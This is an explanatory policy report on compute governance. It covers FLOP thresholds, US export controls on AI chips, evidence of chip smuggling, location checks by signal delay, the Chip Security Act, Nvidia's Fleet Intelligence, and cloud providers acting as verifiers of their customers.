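# Compute governance and how it combines with AI evaluations, deployment limits and liability insurance

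## What hardware-based regulation covers and what it can be combined with

Compute governance regulates artificial intelligence through its hardware: the specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the amount of calculation they perform. "Compute" means processing power and, by extension, the chips that supply it. The approach became prominent in October 2022, when the United States banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI. Safety laws have since adopted it, often using the amount of computation that went into a model to determine whether its developer must test it or report on it.

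Governments that count chips or calculations usually do so to support another measure, such as testing a powerful model before its release, stopping the release, or ensuring that some party has enough money to pay for the damage. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) is the fullest general account of what hardware regulation can contribute. It relies on argument and illustration more than on measurement, and its nineteen authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, disagree about which of the measures it describes would be desirable.

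### Training, inference and the case for acting on chips

A developer makes a model in a training run, in which software works through an enormous body of text or other data and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine its output. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference. Training takes far more computation than a single inference. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal analysis by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, cites an estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) and a single inference about 3 × 10^11. By that estimate, the training run used about as much computation as a trillion inferences.

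Popular models answer so many requests that inference takes most of the world's AI compute. Sastry and colleagues cite Amazon's estimate that inference made up 90% of its workload, and Google's that it took 60% of the energy the company spent on machine learning from 2019 to 2021. For a regulator, it matters more how concentrated the chips are. Training a frontier model takes thousands of linked chips, while running one copy of it may take only a few dozen, which can be almost anywhere. Hardware rules are therefore effective for regulating training and mass deployment, but much less so for a small operator with a stolen or downloaded copy.

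Sastry and colleagues base the case for regulating compute on four properties, three of which are that it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. It is detectable because large installations use a lot of power and space. 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking, and the building that houses them needs permits and is visible in satellite images, although the images don't show which model is inside. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can unplug it or cut its network connection. A published algorithm can't be cut off this way, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their speed and memory, whereas there is no comparable unit for a research team's talent.

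The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and in 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for the finest grades of chip. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. These shares date from 2020 to 2023 and will have shifted, but the argument holds as long as there are few suppliers. The same paper estimates that data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of high-end chips made in 2022, so rules aimed at them can exempt phones, laptops and games consoles.

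Hardware-based regulation will cover less over time. Each year, better algorithms reach a given level of performance with less computation and a dollar buys more operations. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many smaller sites. Sastry and colleagues respond that the most capable models will still come from whoever has the most compute. That is a good response to concerns about the most capable models, but a weaker one, as they concede, to concerns about a fixed capability such as help with designing a pathogen, which stays equally dangerous once a cheap model has it. Hardware rules don't cover AlphaFold 2, the protein-folding system, which needed fewer than 10^23 operations. Nor do they cover the removal of safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which researchers did with one graphics processor and $200.

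### The levers

Sastry and colleagues identify three functions that compute can serve in AI governance. Visibility is the ability to see who is developing and deploying advanced AI, and on what scale. Allocation means influencing which systems get built, when and by whom, by directing computing power towards some projects or countries and away from others. Enforcement is the ability to prevent or respond to rule violations. These functions overlap. For example, a government that withholds chips from a company as a penalty is both allocating compute and enforcing a rule.

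The levers that serve these functions act on quite different things, from a chip's circuitry to a building permit.

| Lever | Object acted on | Actor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | The training run, measured in total FLOP | Legislature or executive | US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025): developers notify the government of runs above 10^26 operations |
| Chip export licence | The chip at the border | Export-control agency | US restrictions of October 2022 on sales to China |
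| Customer check | The cloud account | Cloud provider, on government orders | Identity checks on foreign customers under the same executive order |
| Location check | The chip after its sale | Exporter, chip maker or inspector | End-user checks that chips are still with the last reported owner |
| On-chip mechanism | The chip's circuitry and firmware | Chip designer, with a regulator | A licence that must be renewed or the chip slows down or stops (proposal) |
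| Compute cap | The size of a cluster or training run | Government or treaty body | Limits on fast links between chips, so that large clusters cannot form (proposal) |
| Subsidised access | Computing time | Public funder | The US National AI Research Resource, for researchers outside the large companies |
| Siting and power limit | The building and its grid connection | State, county or city | New York's pause on new data centres above 50 megawatts (July 2026) |

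The measures in the table differ greatly in how ready they are for use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a preprint by a computer engineer, reviews the policy and engineering literature and rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point readiness scale. It rates cloud billing records as deployable now and customer checks as near-term, while meters built into chips still require research. The ratings depend on what others have published, and where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Even so, the ratings are a reason not to assume that a legislature could require any measure in the table immediately.

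Governments could also allocate compute in bolder ways than subsidizing research. Sastry and colleagues consider an annual quota on chip production, and a public body that would buy most leading chips, hold them in reserve and release them at a pace it judged safe. They also note that chips would become more expensive for everyone, stored chips would lose value, and officials would have a power over a whole field of technology that societies rarely give them.

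### Limits on data-centre sites and electricity

Siting and power limits advanced quickly in 2026, mostly for reasons unrelated to model safety. New York's legislature passed a 12-month freeze on data-centre permits in early June (Dalban, 2026, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that made New York the first state with a data-centre moratorium. The order halts new projects that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study the effects on the grid, water, air quality and climate goals (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). At the time, projects with a combined demand of over 12 gigawatts, including data centres, were seeking grid connections in the state. Some lawmakers want to go further, and a bill with stringent rules for data centres was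 on its way to Hochul's desk on 2 December (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*).

Elsewhere, local governments have taken most of the action. By July, fourteen state legislatures had bills to restrict new data centres, by Data Center Watch's count, and Maine's passed one that the governor vetoed. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, according to Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*. In California, some cities have gone further than the state. La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* describes seven new state laws that mainly require disclosure, impact studies and protection of the grid, while Oakland and San Francisco stopped approvals outright in October.

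In the November elections, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures against data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of pending bills. In New Mexico, a 1,400-acre campus for Oracle and OpenAI became an election issue, and governor-elect Deb Haaland has pledged to pause large new projects on her first day in office. Legislators there are discussing a moratorium of perhaps 18 months, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026).

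These measures were designed for other purposes and are poorly targeted as AI policy. New York's criterion is electricity, with a threshold of 50 megawatts. A cluster of 20,000 H100s could stay under that threshold and still complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, enough to cross the European Union's threshold, in about 20 days (at 30% of the chips' peak speed). A larger building full of ordinary web servers would exceed the 50-megawatt limit. The moratorium also does not apply to existing data centres, and a developer can build in another state. American governments have shown that they are willing to refuse permits and power to AI infrastructure, but so far they have not tied that refusal to how a company tests or releases its models.

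### Estimating training compute

A threshold in FLOP works only if a developer can tell on which side of it a model will fall, preferably before training starts. For language models the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments into which software splits the training text. The factor of six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the estimate that Pistillo and colleagues cite. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and the formula then counts only those.

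Take a model with 500 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

A model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP would carry the heavier duties of the EU's AI Act, which presumes a systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, but would fall below the 10^26 FLOP at which California's law on frontier models begins to apply. Pistillo and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, training compute grows by a factor of ten, the gap between the two thresholds, in about a year and a half.

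Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, and the running time. An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second. With 20,000 of them running at 30% of that speed, training the example model takes 117 days. A cloud provider can make this estimate from its billing records without seeing the model, which is why this method matters for supervision.

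Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that renting the chips for 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million. Their own inputs (the speed and utilisation just given, and $5.60 per chip-hour) yield about $520 million. The $100 million figure matches the 2 × 10^25 FLOP they assume for GPT-4. On the same inputs, reaching the European threshold would cost about $52 million, still far more than a university laboratory could afford, so the correction strengthens their point that such thresholds spare small developers.

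Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for which compute to count. Most published estimates include only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. The EU counts cumulatively, including the generation of synthetic training data and later fine-tuning, which adapts a model to particular tasks. A developer just under a threshold when only pre-training is counted may therefore exceed it under the EU's method, and the difference grows as companies put more of their compute into synthetic data and fine-tuning. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have not set up an independent technical means of verifying the compute figures that developers report.

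### What hardware rules can be combined with

An evaluation mandate is a legal duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities or failures, or to let others test it. The tests may measure how well a model finds flaws in software, or whether determined users can get past its safeguards through prompting. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but this is not a mandate because developers agree to it voluntarily and could in principle stop. Evaluations measure what a model can do, while a compute threshold is only a rough proxy for it. Evaluations also come later and cost more, because they require a model to test, whereas anyone who knows the planned number of parameters and training tokens can estimate compute in advance. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want the threshold used as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and they reject it as a measure of risk in its own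 right.

A deployment limit is a rule or order that restricts whether, to whom or how a company may release or use a model. Limits range from a requirement to vet customers to a suspension. Most product regulation works at this stage, and Sastry and colleagues expect AI law to do so too, but they doubt that this would be enough. Thieves can copy a model and run it in secret. A model confined to a harmless-looking task might still design a pathogen that then spreads freely. Some of the gravest risks could arise inside the company before any release. They conclude that deployment rules need to be combined with regulation earlier in the process, and that compute is the most practical place to apply it.

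Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. It applies after the harm occurs, but the prospect of paying should make developers more careful beforehand. Negligence claims commonly depend on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that, even where no statute mentions compute, a court might treat a very large training run as a sign that the developer had reason to expect dangerous abilities. The article describes no ruling that has done so. A more serious weakness of liability is that a company may be judgment-proof, meaning its assets are too small to pay for the damage it could do, so the threat of a larger award does not make it more careful. Sastry and colleagues would reserve the more intrusive compute controls for dangers of this scale, where later payment cannot make up for the loss.

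Liability insurance pays what the insured party legally owes to those it has harmed, up to a stated limit. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets causes $10 billion of harm. Without insurance, it can pay its victims at most $1 billion. A policy with a $3 billion limit raises that to $4 billion and leaves $6 billion unpaid. Insurance therefore only partly solves the judgment-proof problem, in which a defendant can't pay all it owes. Its effect on safety depends on how premiums are set. If careful and careless developers pay the same premium, insurance lowers the financial cost of carelessness. To charge them differently, an insurer needs reliable information about which models each developer has trained, how it tested them and where they run.

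### Three roles for hardware

Hardware can support evaluations, deployment limits and liability insurance in three ways. The first is as a coverage test, in which the amount of compute used to train a model determines whether the rules apply to its developer. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because small models of that kind might help design weapons. Such a test requires no control over chips, and Sastry and colleagues point out that a law can use training compute solely to determine who has duties that are otherwise unrelated to hardware. This makes the test easy to enact, but the main safeguard against evasion is then the developer's own calculation of how much compute it used.

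The second role is to provide evidence of what a developer or user did. Sastry and colleagues describe a case in which investigators have traced a harmful output to a particular model. If cloud providers must report large-scale use, their records can help identify who was running the model, which gives an injured party somebody to sue. Tracing the output to the model is the difficult step, because billing records show who rented the chips but reveal little about what the chips produced.

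Rules can be enforced by withholding computing power from those who break them. In an example that Sastry and colleagues take from earlier work by Egan and Heim, a developer planning a large deployment on rented chips would first have to submit audit results, and the provider could cut off access if violations were discovered later. Sastry and colleagues would have a regulator set the conditions rather than leave the decision to the provider, which earns money by granting access. This arrangement covers only developers who rent chips. Google, Amazon and Meta own their data centres, so a government that wanted the same control over them would have to regulate the supply of chips or the chips themselves.

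## US chip export controls and checks on where chips are

The United States already regulates the supply of AI chips through export licences. A company that wants to send a controlled chip to certain countries must apply to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can refuse. Officials designed these controls to hold back China's military and its AI companies, and a Chinese developer can't get a licence by showing that its models are safe. Still, export licensing is the largest working example of a government withholding compute. Since 2025, members of Congress have been trying to require verification of where exported chips are.

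### From the October 2022 ban to case-by-case licences

The original rule of October 2022 covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with slower links. A year later BIS dropped the link-speed criterion, and Nvidia designed the H20, which stayed under the new limits on processing speed but had fast memory, which is useful for inference. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20 too.

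The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, extended export licensing to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries received a quota worth about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips each through 2027, and adversaries could buy almost nothing. The rule also covered the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which combined a compute threshold with a limit on where a model could be sent. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before most companies had to comply. That August, the White House agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips in China in exchange for 15% of the revenue, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025). In December it also agreed to sales of the H200, a much faster chip than the H20.

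BIS wrote the H200 decision into a regulation that took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, the agency reviewed applications to export such chips to China under a presumption of denial, which in effect barred the exports, according to *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) by the law firm Morgan Lewis. BIS now considers some of these applications case by case. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that controlled sales to China would strengthen the American technology industry.

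### How a chip's speed decides its licence

The regulation measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's peak speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip handles several number lengths, the highest result applies. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

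990 × 16 = 15,840

The H200 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but its score under the export rules is the same because speed is multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. Without this weighting, a chip would appear twice as powerful if its maker quoted its speed for 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

Since October 2023, the main threshold for requiring a licence to export chips to China has been a TPP of 4,800. The H200 exceeds it, so exporters must apply. The January 2026 rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), adds higher limits that determine which of the two kinds of review a chip gets. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth (the rate at which it reads and writes data) is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both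 conditions, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just under the TPP limit, at about 20,900. Nvidia's newer B200, from its Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000 and does not qualify.

A low enough number only gets an application considered. The destination, the route and the buyer's headquarters also count:

| Application | Review policy |
|---|---|
| H200 from the United States to a buyer in China, with all certifications | Case by case |
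| The same sale without the certifications | Presumption of denial |
| H200 re-exported from Malaysia to China | Presumption of denial |
| H200 to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia | Presumption of denial |
| B200 to a buyer in China | Presumption of denial |

The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them. Exports of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50%, by total TPP, of what the company has shipped for use in the United States. If Nvidia has delivered a million H200s to American customers, it can send at most 500,000 to China. The buyer may not be a military user and must have a procedure for checking who its own customers are. BIS and other agencies then decide whether to grant the licence, and they can refuse it even if the exporter meets every condition.

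### What the January rule tests

The rule requires independent testing in the United States before every shipment. A laboratory confirms that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed are no higher than the exporter declared, and it may do so on a sample it chooses from each batch. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release described this as a test of "performance and security", but the regulation lists only performance specifications for the laboratory to confirm. The rule does not require anyone to evaluate what AI models trained on the chips can do.

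One condition also covers models. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass on model weights (the trained parameters) to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS approves. The exporter must also list any intended remote users located or headquartered in China or seven other countries. These conditions resemble deployment limits, but they depend on who receives the model and apply equally to dangerous and harmless models. The exporter must rely largely on what the buyer reports, although BIS can check the certifications by any method it considers appropriate.

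*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises licensing records showing that the agency had cleared nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. All the approved chips together would fill about 44 clusters of 20,000. If the chips matched the H200's speed and ran at 30% of peak, each cluster could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 195 days. However, none of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The approvals are therefore better evidence of how officials used their discretion than of China's actual chip supply.

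### Evidence of smuggling

Most of the evidence on smuggling comes from prosecutions, trade records and journalists, and it shows individual routes better than the total volume. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving through regional trade routes in transactions from 2022 to 2025. Some buyers used shell companies or research projects as cover. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, but buying chips in Singapore is not smuggling.

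Prosecutors have alleged much larger amounts. In November 2025 the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia, and in March 2026 it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable. The same outlet cites a House committee report that concluded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, had used restricted Nvidia chips. These are allegations and a committee's finding, and they cover only cases investigators discovered.

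Bloomberg found evidence of restricted Blackwell chips in a Chinese data centre, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*. The data centre was in Shanghai, and the manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed it had originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. A licence system that checks the buyer only at the time of export would not catch such a transfer.

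Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now acknowledges that its chips are being smuggled. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. Nvidia sells to computer makers, who sell servers to data centres and cloud providers, and Huang said the chips were diverted further down that chain. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips.

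The Megaspeed case shows the limits of manual inspection. Huang had earlier defended Nvidia's dealings with the company by saying Nvidia had counted all its chips there. At the hearing, he said Megaspeed had blocked some inspections and Nvidia's general counsel had then put it on a no-sale list, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is investigating. On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods.

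### Locating a chip by signal delay

Checking a chip's location over the network is cheaper than sending an inspector, can be done every day, and doesn't require anyone to be let into the building. The check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, and it needs a server at a known location and a chip that holds a secret cryptographic key.

1. The server sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
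2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signed reply.
3. The server checks the signature against the chip's public key. A valid signature identifies the chip, and the new random number rules out a recording of an old reply.
4. The server stops the timer and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

The calculation is:

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

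Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. In 10 milliseconds it covers 2,000 km, so a chip that replies within that time is at most about 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and both the network equipment and the signing take time. Anyone trying to deceive the server can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't speed it up.

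How useful the result is depends on where the server is. A chip in Shanghai would take at least 38 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, about 3,800 km away, so a 10-millisecond reply rules Shanghai out. But Guangzhou is only about 800 km from Hanoi, so a chip that replies to a server in Hanoi in 10 milliseconds could be in Vietnam or southern China. Regulators would need servers close to the data centres, and ideally several of them, to narrow the chip's possible location to the area where their ranges overlap.

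The method can fail if a smuggler extracts the chip's secret key and has an ordinary computer next to the server answer in its place. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km per second, so if a smuggler could have built a radio link, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 1,500 km. A chip that doesn't reply may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, switched off or behind a firewall. A chip that does reply can still be shipped elsewhere the next day.

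Even a perfect location check does not show who is using a chip or whether it is training a frontier model, answering customers' questions or sitting idle. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a company can use chips in another country without importing any components. The Commerce Department responded to this gap in November 2026 with a separate rule on remote access.

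### The Chip Security Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with six colleagues. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* reported that the original text would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days of enactment. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) received that August allowed one year. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, expects it to make export controls on advanced chips more effective.

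The bill has since become more flexible. The most detailed recent text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered to the annual defence bill in June. It would require the Commerce Secretary to study the available methods and report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. From then on, every covered chip sent abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted it.

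The mechanism can be outside the chip. Signal-delay checks qualify, as do regular on-site audits and signed statements from a trusted company that continuously controls the chips and can account for all of them. The Secretary could require different mechanisms in different regions, keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require anyone in the supply chain to provide the information. Violations would carry the same penalties as other breaches of export law. The text exempts chips in the United States and those not designed or marketed for AI data centres.

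Under the bill, the final rule "may" require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's location, so the Secretary would decide whether to impose that duty. A Reuters explainer from late November, carried by The Standard, instead describes notification of suspected diversion as a requirement of the bill. The Secretary could also waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and other conditions were met.

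The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 42–0 on 26 March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025), but neither chamber had passed it as a separate bill. Its supporters tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. By November the Senate's version included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The House had passed its version without comparable provisions, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), so Huizenga's June amendment had evidently not succeeded.

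Press reports about Megaspeed's ties to Nvidia's chief executive then gave the bill's supporters new momentum. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills in the final defence package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* cites unnamed sources who said that he was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, that the bills had changed little and that the package could appear within days. Both chambers must still pass the package and the president must sign it, but enactment is likely because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades.

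### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement

On 30 November, three days before Huang's public testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. According to the statement quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*, the software is meant to let these companies verify the identity and location of their chips during BIS audits. Nvidia will also continue its physical inspections after delivery.

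Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025, mainly as a tool for running data centres, and made it generally available in May 2026. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers, and the program sends measurements to a cloud service that Nvidia operates. According to Tom's Hardware, the software estimates location from these measurements and from network delay. It also checks cryptographically that components are genuine and correctly configured, but TecnoAndroid reports this feature only for the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin. The H200, the most advanced chip that the January rule allows into China, belongs to the older Hopper generation, so Fleet Intelligence offers weaker proof of identity for it than for the chips the rule keeps out.

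Before the announcement, the software was optional for customers. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling because an operator with something to hide could decline to use it. In Southeast Asia, cloud companies reportedly already had to enrol to get official partner status. The new requirement goes further, but it applies to neoclouds, so a smuggler can avoid it by buying through a shell company that doesn't rent out computing power.

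Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. That is less than an eighth of the number BIS approved for Chinese buyers alone. Nvidia has not announced penalties for customers who refuse, a start date, or how it will verify locations during audits. Because the requirement is company policy, Nvidia can change it on its own. The Chip Security Act would give the government its own power to demand the information.

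### Objections to tracking and kill switches

Nvidia long opposed mandatory tracking. "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products," the company said in response to earlier proposals, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. An industry group that Nvidia belongs to called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's announcement weakens this objection, because the company now requires customers to use software that it says can locate chips. But so far the software has run mostly for customers who chose to install it, and nobody has published a test against a smuggler who controls the server and wants to defeat the software.

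The security objection is harder to dismiss. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a built-in location function could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Huizenga's June text addresses part of this concern. It does not direct the Secretary to require physical changes to the hardware for location checks, or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity, and a company could comply through audits instead. But a network check still needs software and keys that attackers can target, and the text leaves the detailed study of new vulnerabilities to an assessment due within two years of enactment.

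If chips had a kill switch, which would let someone disable them remotely, customers would have to trust that neither the US government nor a hacker would use it. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported that Nvidia denies its software has one, and Jacobs explains that the software can monitor chips but can't switch them off or change how they behave. The June text does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Without either feature, if a chip turns up in Shanghai, the authorities can prosecute the seller or refuse its next shipment, but they can't disable the chip remotely.

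In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20 chip. Beijing has also warned Nvidia against adding security vulnerabilities to its products, and Chinese officials blocked domestic technology companies from buying its hardware after security reviews, according to Parameter's *Nvidia (NVDA) Stock*. Nvidia replies that customers install and manage the monitoring software and can inspect its code. A foreign government may still object that the measurements go to an American company's cloud. The dispute could also make part of the January rule ineffective, because an export licence has no effect if the buyer's government refuses the chips.

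### Location data for evaluators, regulators and insurers

Neither the January rule nor the June text of the Chip Security Act connects chip locations to model safety. The data would go to the Commerce Department for export enforcement. The work on these controls is similarly narrow. C4ADS traced purchases, and the law firms explained licence conditions. Whether location data could support other safety rules therefore has to be inferred from what the data contains.

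A reliable count of the chips at one site would help to check a developer's claim about training compute, though the chips' location would reveal nothing about a model's abilities. A developer with only 20,000 H200s could perform at most 2 × 10^26 operations on 16-bit numbers in 117 days, or 4 × 10^26 on 8-bit numbers. The count can't confirm a claim below that maximum, because the chips might have run at 10% or 40% of their peak speed. Fleet Intelligence also records how busy the chips are and how fast data moves between them. An evaluator could learn much more about a training run from these measurements than from location. At present the measurements are meant to help customers run their data centres, and Nvidia does not automatically receive even the location data from every customer.

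A regulator that has ordered a company to stop offering a model could use a register of chips and their current users to find out which data centres to contact and whose law applies to them. The register would not show which of those data centres was running the model, so the regulator would also need the operator's records or access to the software on the servers.

An insurer would have a similar problem if its policy covered a developer's models only while they ran at three named sites. Location checks could confirm that the insured chips were still there, but they would not detect a thief running a copied model on other hardware. They also would not show how well the developer protects its models from theft, which would matter for the premium.

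## Cloud providers as checkers of their customers

Tracking a chip shows where it is but not who is using it. A cloud provider that owns the chip, however, has an account, a contract and a bill for each customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators use this relationship. Early AI rules, including the EU's AI Act, rely heavily on what developers report about themselves and provide for few spot checks. Cloud providers could check some of those reports, much as banks identify their clients and block illicit payments. Heim, Fist and colleagues judge the scheme "likely" to be technically feasible, based on a review of techniques that providers already had in 2024.

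### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

Heim and colleagues give providers four roles. Suppose a start-up rents 10,000 H100 chips for 90 days to train a model. As a securer, the provider guards the building and the network so that nobody steals the model's weights. As a record keeper, it logs the chip-hours and the customer's identity. As a verifier, it compares its records with what the start-up told the regulator. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, they performed about 3 × 10^25 operations, so the start-up would need to explain a declared figure of 8 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold. As an enforcer, the provider limits or refuses the next booking until the start-up complies.

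Record keeping would change a provider's business least, because providers already collect much of the data for billing. Enforcement is a much larger step. Heim and colleagues give the examples of refusing to run an unlicensed model and disabling a system that spreads like a computer worm. Providers already have legal duties to detect and report child sexual abuse material. They can recognise much of it by comparing files with a list of known images, but no such list exists for dangerous models.

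### What the provider can see

A provider has good information about the customer and the size of a job, and much less about its content.

| Question | What the provider can use | Can it answer without reading the customer's data? |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Account, payment and ownership documents | Yes, if the documents are genuine |
| How much compute did the job use? | Chip-hours and how busy the chips were | Yes, approximately |
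| Was it training or inference? | Patterns of chip use and network traffic | Probably, unless the customer disguises it |
| What data went into the model? | The customer's private files | No |
| Did the developer run a particular evaluation? | The customer's private code and results | No |

In a typical training run, thousands of chips work in sync for weeks and constantly exchange data, while little traffic leaves the building. Inference uses smaller groups of chips that work independently, and its traffic rises and falls with the number of users online. A customer could add dummy traffic to make one workload look like the other, and Heim and colleagues list evasion as a problem that still needs research. Newer training methods also blur the difference, because the model spends much of the run generating answers for software to score.

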